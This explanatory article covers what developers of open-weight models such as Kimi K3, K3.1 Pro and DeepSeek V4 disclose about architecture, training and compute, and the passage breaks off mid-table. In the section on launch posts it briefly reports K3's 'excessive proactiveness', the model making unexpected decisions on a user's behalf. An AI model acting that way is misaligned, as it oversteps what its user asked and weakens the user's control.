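# What developers of open-weight frontier models disclose at release, and what they leave out

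## What is an open-weight release, and which documents come with it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone may download. Its developer posts the parameters on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, usually with a summary page, a licence and a long technical report, and announces the model on the company's website. Other developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model as a service. Anyone who downloads the files can count the parameters and test how the model behaves. But the files don't show what data the model was trained on, what the training cost or which safety tests the developer ran, so outsiders depend on what the developer chose to disclose about these.

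### How a model gets its weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure as layers of simple, connected processing nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Program code fixes how the nodes connect, but two models with identical code and different weights can behave completely differently. In discussions of AI releases, "weights" and "parameters" mean the same thing.

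Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out as random numbers, and the developer corrects them by trial and error in a first stage called pre-training. The model reads enormous quantities of text, often with images too, and at each position an algorithm compares its prediction with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is L = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that was certain and correct has a loss of 0; one that gave the right token a 1% chance has a loss of about 4.6. The algorithm then works out how the loss would change if each weight w moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step downhill:

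w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. Bengio and colleagues estimate that repeating this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and reward the good attempts (reinforcement learning). The reward may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer. Both methods adjust the same weights that pre-training produced. If a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, that behavior is stored in the weights, not in a separate set of rules that an administrator could lock, so anyone who has the weights can train it away.

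### What a download allows

Users of a hosted model send prompts and get answers through a company that can log or filter the exchange, change the model overnight, or withdraw it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on private machines with no internet connection, keep the same version indefinitely, train it further on new data, and pass the result on. They can also examine the parameters directly, which a hosted service does not allow. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some research on how models work needs this access.

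The framework, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models, also describes the drawbacks of open release. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot see who uses them or for what. Users can remove the safeguards, sometimes by accident, because further training can weaken them even when the data is harmless. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas corrected open weights help only the users who switch to them. A developer can open a closed model later, but cannot recall a model that people have already copied.

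Hardware requirements limit how much of this freedom an ordinary person can exercise. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerator chips for Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model it released in July 2026. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The cost of the hardware also limits who can audit these models.

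### Open-weight, open source and fully open

People commonly call any downloadable model "open source". The organisations that try to define the term ask for a good deal more.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved open-source software licences, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. The definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes a full description of all the training data, even data the developer cannot share, covering its origin, selection, labelling and filtering. It also includes a list of where to find any data that is public or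 for sale. The developer does not have to release all the raw data. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a companion explanation, calls for all *legally shareable* data.

Contrary to common usage, the definition requires the data information and the training code for "open source weights" as well as for whole systems, so a set of weights released on its own does not qualify, however generous its licence. In slides on the definition, OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source programme offices, listed Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite among the models that do not comply, and gave OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of open source AI.

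The Linux Foundation sorts releases into classes. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) splits the vague word "open" into two properties: *openness*, which is whether a component's licence allows unrestricted use, and *completeness*, which is how many components the developer releases. The current version, LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), defines 17 components in three cumulative classes.

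| Class | Main components | What outsiders can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final parameters, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Class III, plus code for training, inference and evaluation, evaluation data, supporting libraries | Study the training process and check benchmark claims |
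| I, Open Science Model | Classes III and II, plus research paper, datasets, data preprocessing code, intermediate parameters | Audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model |

A fully open model, released with its weights, training data and training code, belongs near the bottom row. The Open Source Initiative's test falls between the last two rows, since it requires the training code and a thorough description of the data, but not all of the data itself. White and colleagues concede that even a release that satisfies Class III does not let outsiders confirm all of its producer's claims.

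Under the Linux Foundation's scheme, a model is either open or not, and only its completeness comes in degrees. White and colleagues warn readers not to mistake their classes for a gradient of openness, so Tse and colleagues misread at least this scheme when they describe both schemes as treating openness as a spectrum. White and colleagues count GPT-J, an early model under the Apache 2.0 licence, as open, but they count BLOOM, built by a large research collaboration, as only "source-available" because its licence restricts what users may do.

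Neither scheme has changed how people talk. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British industry body for open technology, found the meaning of open source AI still unresolved and judged that the Open Source Initiative's definition "did not gain support". OpenUK saw more promise in rating components one by one, as the Linux Foundation does. The term "open-weight" has the advantage of meaning only that the parameters are available.

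Kimi K3 shows why the narrower term, "open-weight", is the right one. In its catalogue entry for the model, the chipmaker NVIDIA lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed" and notes that the developer's model card names no pre-training datasets. Unless the technical report supplies this information, K3 lacks the data card required for even the lowest of the three classes.

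### What is in the package

The weights are a set of very large files. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave K3's total as 1.56 terabytes. That is consistent with the advertised 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. The remainder is presumably scaling factors and parts of the model kept at higher precision.

Several much smaller files make the weights usable. A configuration file lists the number of layers, their widths and similar settings, so that software can put each weight in its place. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one an index; K3's has a vocabulary of about 160,000. With the wrong tokenizer, the model receives gibberish. Inference code carries out the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an answer. Standard software libraries already contain this code for familiar designs, but a new design needs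 new code. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, K3's successor, has the label "custom_code", and its loading instructions include a setting by which users agree to run program files that come with the model. The Open Source Initiative counts inference code as part of the model. The Linux Foundation's framework requires it only from Class II upwards, although no one can run a Class III model without it.

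A licence sets the legal terms. White and colleagues object that developers tend to use software licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, although parameters are data. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for AI models. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3.

The model card is the page most downloaders see first. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* card opens with a short introduction and a table of specifications that lists 93 layers, 104 billion active parameters (those used for any single token), and a context window of about a million tokens. It then gives a long table of benchmark scores, with footnotes on how Moonshot obtained them, followed by instructions for running the model.

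In the technical report, a developer explains how it built the model. LF AI & Data says the report should give readers enough to understand the model's performance, usage and implications, "but not necessarily enough details to reproduce the model". Its framework requires that level of detail only in the research paper and datasets of Class I.

A launch post is an advertisement, but it can also disclose a model's limitations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post for K3, presents prices, showcase projects and a chip that the model designed, then ends with a list of limitations. One is "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when an instruction is ambiguous. The model card on the download page leaves this warning out.

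A system card reports the safety tests and safeguards of a model as deployed. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which wraps several models in an interface, web access and content processing. Content filters are part of the service and do not come with downloaded weights, so part of a typical system card does not apply to an open-weight release, though the tests of the model itself still apply. However, neither the Open Source Initiative's definition nor the Linux Foundation's list of 17 components includes a system card, and the K3 model card does not mention one.

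Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every trained model to come with a short statement of its intended uses and its performance for different groups, such as by age or skin type, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. Gebru and other colleagues had already circulated a similar proposal for data, *Datasheets for Datasets*, in 2018. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing their operating characteristics, and wrote questions about why someone created a dataset, what it contains and how they collected it. The framework's model card and data card follow the same pattern. LF AI & Data recommend that a model card cover intended uses, risks and mitigations as well as evaluation. K3's card covers evaluation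 thoroughly but has no section on risks or mitigations.

### When the documents arrive

Moonshot's two flagship launches of 2026 each took place over about two weeks rather than on a single day. On 16 July, Moonshot made K3 available to customers through its apps and paid API and published the launch post. The research firm SemiAnalysis takes this date from the company's blog index. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July and said a later technical report would give further details of the architecture, training and evaluations. At that point, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page was a placeholder with a countdown clock.

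Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as promised. It published the technical report and some of its infrastructure code with them, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). For the eleven days between the launch post and the release, K3 was in practice a closed model. According to the launch post, it had 2.8 trillion parameters and used 16 of its 896 expert sub-networks at a time. The model card, but not the post, gives the number of active parameters, which largely determines how much computation each token takes.

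Kimi K3.1 Pro followed a similar path in the autumn. It arrived on Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, with the weights due by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were out. Before then, Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" so far described only an intention, which is fair, and that nobody outside the company could check its figures, which goes too far. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had published its own score by launch day, as Willison noted. Outsiders can benchmark a hosted model, but they cannot confirm its size, examine its internals or find out whether it is the same model that will later be available for download.

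The larger difference from July is the technical report. Moonshot published one for K3, but none for K3.1 Pro had come to light by 8 November, and the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, remained the main account of how the company made the new model. K3's report presumably still describes most of the design, since TechNode gives both models the same total and active parameter counts. The post-training changed, however. In the launch post, the company attributes the improvement to substantially more computing power for that stage, without giving a figure, and to reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains".

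## What do developers disclose about architecture?

Architecture is the best documented part of an open-weight release, because software needs a model's structure to run it. NVIDIA notes in its software documentation for Moonshot AI's K3 that the released configuration file determines the architecture. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro without a technical report, but Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* still identifies its main change from the configuration file and model card. The files don't show why Moonshot chose each part or how much it helped, so readers mostly have to rely on the company's word for that.

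### The Kimi K3 specification

The table on Moonshot AI's model card for K3 has 21 rows. These have the most bearing on memory and speed:

| Entry | Kimi K3 | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | Storage and memory |
| Activated parameters | 104 billion | Computation for each token |
| Layers | 93, of which 1 dense | How many steps each token passes through in turn |
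| Attention layers | 69 KDA, 24 gated MLA | How memory and computation grow with the length of the text |
| Attention hidden dimension | 7,168 | How many numbers represent a token between layers |
| Attention heads | 96 | Parallel attention calculations in each layer |
| Experts | 896, with 16 selected per token, plus 2 shared | Total capacity, and the share of it in use |
| Latent dimension / expert hidden dimension | 3,584 / 3,072 | The size of each expert |
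| Context length | 1,048,576 tokens | The longest text the model accepts |
| Quantization | MXFP4 weights, MXFP8 activations | Bits per number, in storage and in calculation |

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token by itself. In 92 of K3's layers, this network is a mixture of experts. A small network called the router scores all 896 experts for each token and picks 16, while the two shared experts process every token. The first layer is "dense", meaning it has a single feed-forward network that every token uses.

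K3 also compresses the token before it reaches the selected experts. The layer reduces the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584, the experts work at that width, and the layer expands the combined result again. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 NVFP4A16*, a page for a converted copy of the model, gives the same shapes from the weight files. Each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million parameters. At the full width it would have twice as many. All the routed experts together come to

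3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 896 × 92 = 2,722,740,830,208

which is about 98% of the model. The files confirm this number exactly. When a testing company converted the experts to another number format, as Patronus AI's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* records, its software counted 85,085,650,944 blocks of 32 weights each. Multiplying the two gives the same thirteen digits.

### Why 104 billion parameters are active

K3 selects 16 of 896 experts (1.8%) for each token but uses 3.7% of its parameters, because some parts of the model process every token. The listed dimensions and the matrix shapes in the files imply that the selected experts account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters, attention for 36 billion and the shared experts for 12 billion. The rest are in compression, routing, the dense layer and the output layer.

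The eleven-day wait for Kimi K3's weights mattered because readers did not yet have the active parameter count. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, which DeepLearning.AI published during the wait, listed it as undisclosed. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 would have given 50 billion, less than half the true figure. Because a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, an estimate of computation per token based on that figure would have been too low by the same factor.

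The programmer Tim Rots has since independently implemented Moonshot AI's design from the technical report. His version has 2.778 trillion parameters in total and 104.1 billion active, while the report gives 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion. His vision encoder matches the report's at 401 million parameters.

Using only a small share of a model's parameters for each token saves computation but not memory. The model may use any of its experts for the next token, so a server has to keep all of them in memory.

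### Two kinds of attention

In standard attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the query with the key of every earlier token and mixes the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. The model must therefore keep all earlier keys and values in memory, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

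Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces this growing store with a matrix of fixed size. According to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head keeps one matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, a SemiAnalysis article, give the rule for updating it. With S for the matrix and q, k and v for the query, key and value of token t:

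uₜ = βₜ (vₜ − (DₜSₜ₋₁)ᵀkₜ)

Sₜ = DₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜuₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

First, Dₜ decays the old contents of the matrix. The model then retrieves the value that the decayed matrix holds for the new key and subtracts it from the new value. It writes back only this difference, scaled by βₜ, so new information corrects the old entry instead of being added to it in full. Finally, the model uses the query to read the output oₜ from the matrix.

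KDA's contribution is in Dₜ. The earlier Gated DeltaNet faded the whole matrix at one rate, whereas KDA fades each channel at its own rate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA is still restricted to a single number, βₜ, for the strength of each correction across all channels.

This saves a lot of memory. At 32 bits per number, the matrices for all 69 KDA layers take up 69 × 96 × 128 × 128 × 4 bytes, or about 0.43 GB, however long the text is.

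But a matrix of fixed size can't hold every detail of a million tokens. K3 therefore uses multi-head latent attention (MLA) in every fourth layer and in the last one. MLA still compares each token with all the earlier ones, but it stores a compressed entry of 576 numbers per token instead of the 24,576 needed for separate keys and values for 96 heads. At 16 bits per number, storing these entries for a text of the maximum length takes about 29 GB for the 24 MLA layers, and would take about 112 GB if all 93 layers used MLA. "Gated" means that the model learns to scale the output of the attention step up or down.

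Chen and colleagues warn against taking such figures as the real cost of a service. Servers save work by reusing the results for text that several requests share, such as a long set of instructions. A KDA matrix reflects everything up to one position and can't be returned to an earlier one, so the server has to save copies along the way. The popular serving program vLLM saves one about every 32,000 tokens. At that rate, the copies for a full-length text take up about 14 GB, and the memory for KDA grows with length after all. Chen and colleagues also found MLA a poor fit for agents, which keep adding long tool outputs to an already long text, and suspected that Moonshot would replace it in a future model.

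Moonshot did so about three months later. According to Raschka's reading of the configuration file, K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 KDA layers, but in the other 24 layers, a learned indexer selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token to attend to.

K3 has no positional encoding, the usual way of giving a model each token's position in the text. Rots explains that K3 gets information about order from KDA's fading instead. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, this choice lets the model handle a million tokens without a separate method for extending its context length.

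### Connections between layers

In most language models each layer adds its output to a running sum, and later layers see only the sum. By the ninetieth layer, the contribution of the first is hard to pick out. Moonshot's Attention Residuals let a layer weigh earlier results separately:

hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢ bᵢ, where the weights αᵢ are a softmax over scores for the earlier results bᵢ

Each layer uses its own learned vector to compute scores, which a softmax turns into positive weights that add up to 1. To limit traffic between chips, K3 groups its layers into seven blocks of twelve and one of nine, and each layer applies these weights to the finished blocks, the original input and the partial sum of its own block. Raschka, citing the technical report, says this adds about 4% overhead to training and 2% to running the model, and gives a small but consistent improvement.

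Anyone can confirm that the mechanism is there by finding the vectors for these scores in the released weights, but testing the claimed improvement would require training a second model without the mechanism.

### What explains the size of the download

MXFP4 stores weights in groups of 32. Each weight takes 4 bits and each group shares an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. At that rate, 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.49 TB, while the download is 1.56 TB.

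The card's entry "MXFP4 weights" suggests that the format applies throughout, but it applies only to the routed experts. Patronus AI found attention, the shared experts, the output layer and the vision parts unquantized. The Hugging Face user hudabey, in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, describes the same division and gives the precision of the other parts as 16 bits. This accounts for the gap:

- Routed experts: 2.723 trillion weights at 4.25 bits take up 1.446 TB.
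- Everything else: about 57 billion weights at 16 bits take up 0.114 TB.

The total is 1.56 TB. The sizes of the individual files also match the three-to-one pattern of KDA to MLA attention layers, so a reader could spot the pattern without opening the files. In a listing of a copy of the repository on Hugging Face, the first weight file is followed by files of 17 GB, 17 GB and 16.6 GB, and every fourth file from there is the smaller size. An MLA layer has about 210 million fewer attention parameters than a KDA layer, which at 16 bits per parameter is 0.42 GB, about the difference between the two file sizes.

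The division also affects speed. When K3 writes for a single user, the 49 billion expert parameters it uses for each token take up about 26 GB, while the other 55 billion take up about 111 GB. That may be why NVIDIA's converted version of the model, *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026), cuts the main attention matrices to 8 bits as well.

Moonshot applied quantization during post-training, according to the card, so that the model could adapt to the lower precision. The files show the result but not how Moonshot produced it. Hudabey notes that no higher-precision release exists, and converting the weights back to 16 bits would not recover the detail lost to rounding. The other half of the entry, 8-bit activations, refers to the numbers the model computes as it runs. Users can choose a different precision for these, and Patronus AI ran its copy with 16-bit activations.

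### Errors in the card, the settings and the code

The card is inconsistent about video. Moonshot writes in the introduction that K3 understands text, images and video, and later reports scores on two video benchmarks, 90.0 on Video-MME and 82.1 on MMVU. But the modality row of the specification table lists only "Text, Image". NVIDIA includes video among the inputs, so the row is probably incomplete.

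The configuration file for Moonshot AI's K3 wrongly marks every linear layer for 4-bit storage. The user erenyeager-1, who built a miniature version of the model for debugging, found that only the routed experts are stored that way in the weights. Anyone who relied on the file alone would get the precision of the attention layers wrong.

The code that Moonshot published could not load the weights it published. In each KDA layer, values called A_log help control the fading. The code defined 96 of these values, one per head, but the files contained 128. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page, a contributor reported that the last 32 values were exactly zero in all 69 layers, which suggests they are padding. The contributor then compared the shapes of all 2,460 tensors (arrays of weights) outside the routed experts and found no other mismatch. With the padding removed, the full model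 ran and produced coherent text.

The maker of the miniature had instead read the same 128 numbers as one value per channel, shared by all the heads. The zeros make that reading unlikely, as does the fact that vLLM uses only the first 96 values. The files establish the shape of every tensor, but what the numbers mean depends on the code that uses them, and here the official code was wrong.

Configuration files are generally more complete than technical reports. Rots counted nine fields that the technical report's specification table does not specify, and he had to find evidence for a default value for each. The configuration file gives many such details, including the exact order of the layers and the size of each compressed entry in multi-head latent attention (MLA).

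### The claim of a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency

Moonshot's main claim for the design is that K3 improves "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active. DeepLearning.AI's article explains the measure as improvement in the model for a given amount of computing. If C(L) is the computing power that a recipe needs to bring the prediction error down to L, the claim is that

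C(L) for K2 ÷ C(L) for K3 ≈ 2.5

This concerns training. K3 is no cheaper to run than K2, since it uses more than three times as many parameters for each token.

Moonshot AI explains the gain differently across its documents. On the model card, it lists the gain under "New Architecture" and attributes it to KDA, Attention Residuals and the sparser expert layers. In the technical report's abstract, as in the earlier launch post, it also credits "refined training and data recipes". The fuller explanation is more credible because the company changed all these things between the two models, so someone who read only the card would give the architecture too much credit.

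The usual evidence for such a claim is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and leaves the rest unchanged. For Attention Residuals, Chen and colleagues cite a 1.25-fold gain in computing efficiency over ordinary connections. If gains multiplied, everything else would account for a factor of 2, but gains often overlap, and the card and the abstract give only the total. The three-to-one ratio of KDA to MLA comes from Kimi Linear, an earlier research model that Raschka puts at 48 billion parameters. K3 is nearly sixty times larger. The ratio may well still be the best one at that size, but no one can tell from the finished weights.

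Outsiders also can't recover the 2.5 figure by comparing the finished K2 and K3 models, even though both sets of weights are public, because the models differ in size, data and training. A fair test would need Moonshot's data to train a series of smaller models under each recipe and compare the curves. Rots cites the company's private data as one reason his implementation can't reproduce K3's results.

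Some technical claims are easier to check. KDA's fading has a lower limit, which is −5 in the released settings. The Hugging Face user Oratis explains why in study notes on Moonshot AI's report. The fast method of computing KDA handles 16 tokens at a time and divides by their accumulated fading. The result could grow too large for a 16-bit number, but the limit keeps it below e⁸⁰, which fits, so the chip's fastest circuits can do the whole calculation. Readers can check that bound with a calculator. Rots also compared a block-by-block version of KDA with the token-by-token rule, and the results agreed to within 7 × 10⁻¹⁶.

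The technical report describes some alternatives that did worse, including the unlimited fading of Kimi Linear, which forced part of the calculation onto slower circuits, and a vision encoder that started from SigLIP, an existing image model. According to Oratis, that encoder produced larger and more erratic corrections during training, while one trained from scratch was steadier and scored as well. The report includes both examples to justify Moonshot's choices, not to record what it tried and gave up. Chen and colleagues report that Jianlin, a Moonshot researcher, said the company kept MLA partly because it had not yet found a better design. This suggests that Moonshot looked for alternatives, and a list of those it rejected would save other laboratories from repeating the search.

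### How other releases compare

K3's specification table is typical. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from South Korea's state-backed programme for national AI models, has a similar table listing layers, heads, routed and shared experts, and vocabulary. It also lists the model's native context length separately from the length reached with an extension method, a useful distinction that many headline figures omit. genaiassembling gives the corresponding parameter counts for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large Chinese model.

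| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |

Developers of closed models usually withhold even these two counts. As the table shows, K3 uses a slightly greater share of its parameters than K2 did, although Moonshot says that K3 "scales up MoE sparsity". K3 uses a very small share of its experts, but its attention layers and shared experts are so large that they raise the overall share.

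Like Moonshot's documents, the A.X K2 report combines details that anyone could find in the weights, such as a gate on the attention output, with claims that the weights can't confirm. The developers say the gate "improves loss convergence", which nobody could check without training the model again. They also explain that they chose 64 attention heads in light of observations that Moonshot published in 2025.

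## What do developers disclose about training methods, compute and cost?

The best technical reports include a fair amount of what another team would need to repeat a training run. They name the optimizer, give learning rates and batch sizes, and describe what went wrong. Developers are less open about how many chips they used, how long they used them and how much it cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the chip hours and cost for its V3 model in December 2024, but its account of how it trained V4 in 2026 includes neither.

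### The recipe for Kimi K2

In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot describes pre-training in enough detail to follow the run from start to finish. Moonshot used the optimizer Muon instead of AdamW, which had been the standard choice for years. An optimizer is the algorithm that uses the slope of the loss to calculate how much to change each weight. AdamW bases the size of each weight's change on that weight's own recent slopes. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once, averaging the recent slopes and evening out the strength of the update in different directions so that a few don't dominate. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon substantially outperformed AdamW with the same computing power and data.

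Muon caused trouble in larger models. In a trial with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the attention scores (the results of comparing queries with keys) soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. Moonshot's remedy, MuonClip, looks at the largest score S that each attention head produced in the latest batch. If S exceeds a threshold τ, the optimizer shrinks the weights behind the queries and the keys:

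W_q ← W_q · √(τ/S)  and  W_k ← W_k · √(τ/S)

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so shrinking the weights that produce them multiplies the score by τ/S, where τ is the threshold and S is the head's highest score. K2's threshold was 100. If a head's score reached 400, the optimizer would halve both sets of weights and bring the score back to 100. K2's scores hit the cap early and came down on their own after about 30% of the run. Moonshot also published the unsmoothed loss for every step except those at the very beginning, and the curve has no spikes.

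Moonshot raised the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 500 steps, held it there for 10 trillion tokens, and then lowered it along a cosine curve to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over another 5.5 trillion. Each step used 67 million tokens, which makes about 231,000 steps. Moonshot then trained on 400 billion tokens in windows of about 4,000 tokens and 60 billion in windows of about 32,000, while lowering the learning rate further, to 7 × 10⁻⁶. It extended the window to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales position information. Moonshot doesn't make clear whether the reported total of 15.5 trillion tokens includes these last 460 billion. The learning rates suggest that they were additional, which would add 3%.

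### Longer texts and unstable runs

Attention takes more compute on long texts, so developers do most of the training on short ones and lengthen the context window towards the end. Rots's implementation of Moonshot AI's K3 report has four stages, with windows of 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million tokens, and uses a cosine learning-rate schedule that warms up over the first 1% of training. K3's optimizer is a variant of Muon that updates each attention head separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on V4, lists windows of 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and a million tokens.

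DeepSeek doesn't say how many tokens it trained V4 on at each context length. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives these figures for a much smaller open model: 17.5 trillion tokens at 8,000, then 50 billion at 32,000, 240 billion at 256,000 and 280 billion at 128,000. The developers say that more training at 32,000 did little for long-text benchmarks, so they used most of the extension budget at 256,000, then shortened the window for the last stage to save computation. Because the model uses Moonshot's KDA and Attention Residuals, these numbers are a rough guide for anyone building a model like K3, though K3 is 35 times larger.

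DeepSeek is unusually frank about training instability. V4's loss kept spiking, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the next spike. The company traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. One fix was to cap certain values inside the experts at 10. The other, Anticipatory Routing, breaks the feedback between the router and the rest of the network. At each step, the model processes text with its current weights but chooses experts with older ones. Training runs about 20% slower in this mode, so the system switches it on only when it detects a spike, and later returns to normal. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either fix works.

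*A.X K2 Technical Report* also describes accepting a loss of about 5% in training speed to use a gated form of normalization that kept the run stable. A team choosing between designs can use this figure.

### What another team would still lack

DeepSeek gives V4-Pro's largest batch size, 94.4 million tokens, but says only that batches started from "a small size". It doesn't give a value for Δt or say how long Anticipatory Routing stayed on after a spike. DeepSeek trained the smaller V4-Flash with ordinary dense attention for the first trillion tokens before switching to sparse attention, but says only that this stage was longer for V4-Pro. Moonshot says that it trained K2 on NVIDIA H800s in groups of eight and that the run could use any multiple of 32 groups, but not how many it used. These omissions matter less than the ones about data, because nobody outside the companies has the exact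 mixture or the order in which it was used in training.

Even a second training run with exactly the same settings would probably diverge from the first. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and thousands of chips don't finish their work in a fixed order. DeepSeek wrote routines that fix the order, so that it can replay a faulty stretch of training exactly and look for the cause.

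Moonshot AI has released more of K3's code than of its training settings. In notes on the release, Oratis lists six code repositories under permissive licences. They include the attention routines, the library that distributes experts across many chips, and the platform used to train K3 on computer tasks. Two of the six are demonstration projects that K3 wrote.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

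K2 learned from rewards with a method that Moonshot states as a formula. For a problem x, the model writes K responses y₁ to y_K, and each receives a reward r. Training then minimizes the average over the responses of

[ r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ log( π(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x) ) ]²

where r̄ is the average reward for that problem, and π and π_old are the probabilities that the new and the previous model give to the response. (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold in MuonClip.) The bracket is zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄)/τ, so responses that did better than average become more likely and the others less likely. A small τ allows large changes. Moonshot also penalized responses that ran over a token budget, and lowered the randomness of the model's sampling as training went on. It states the method without values for τ, K or the budgets, and another team would have to find these by experiment.

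K3's post-training starts with supervised examples. genaiassembling reports that Moonshot then trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot merged these into a single model by distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of teacher models. The student generates its own answer, and the teacher for that domain and effort level scores it token by token.

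DeepSeek did much the same with more than ten teachers, and for V4 it dropped its earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning altogether. Its objective is

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities π lie from those of teacher i, and wᵢ is the weight of that teacher. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. The cheaper way is to look only at the token the student chose, but DeepSeek found that this gave noisy estimates and often destabilized training. Moonshot seems to have taken the cheaper way and capped the noise: the newsletter ArXivIQ, summarizing Moonshot AI's report, describes a reward with a fixed limit. Neither company has shown the two methods side by side on the same model, and DeepSeek doesn't list its weights wᵢ.

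NVIDIA gives much more exact figures. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it trained its teacher model for reasoning on 256 problems per update, with 16 responses to each problem and at most 131,072 tokens per response. Nine tenths of the problems were in science, and the rest were split evenly between mathematics and competitive programming. NVIDIA kept the version from after 80 updates. It trained its teacher model for agentic work on 64 problems per update, with 16 attempts at each problem and up to two hours per attempt.

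Some of the most useful disclosures describe mistakes that another team could easily make. On a shared cluster, a more urgent job may interrupt the model halfway through a response. Restarting interrupted responses from scratch gradually trains the model to write short ones, because short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model produces it and resumes from the last one saved.

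### Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

A reader who knows a model's active parameters N and its number of training tokens D can estimate the computation C that pre-training took:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the forward pass, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass computes how the loss depends on the weight and on the layer's inputs, at two operations each, bringing the total to six. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which add fairly little compute in a window of 4,000 tokens and a great deal in a window of a million.

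Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters, so

6 × 32.6 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

The same sum works for any release that gives both numbers:

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 3 billion | 18.1 trillion | 0.3 × 10²⁴ |
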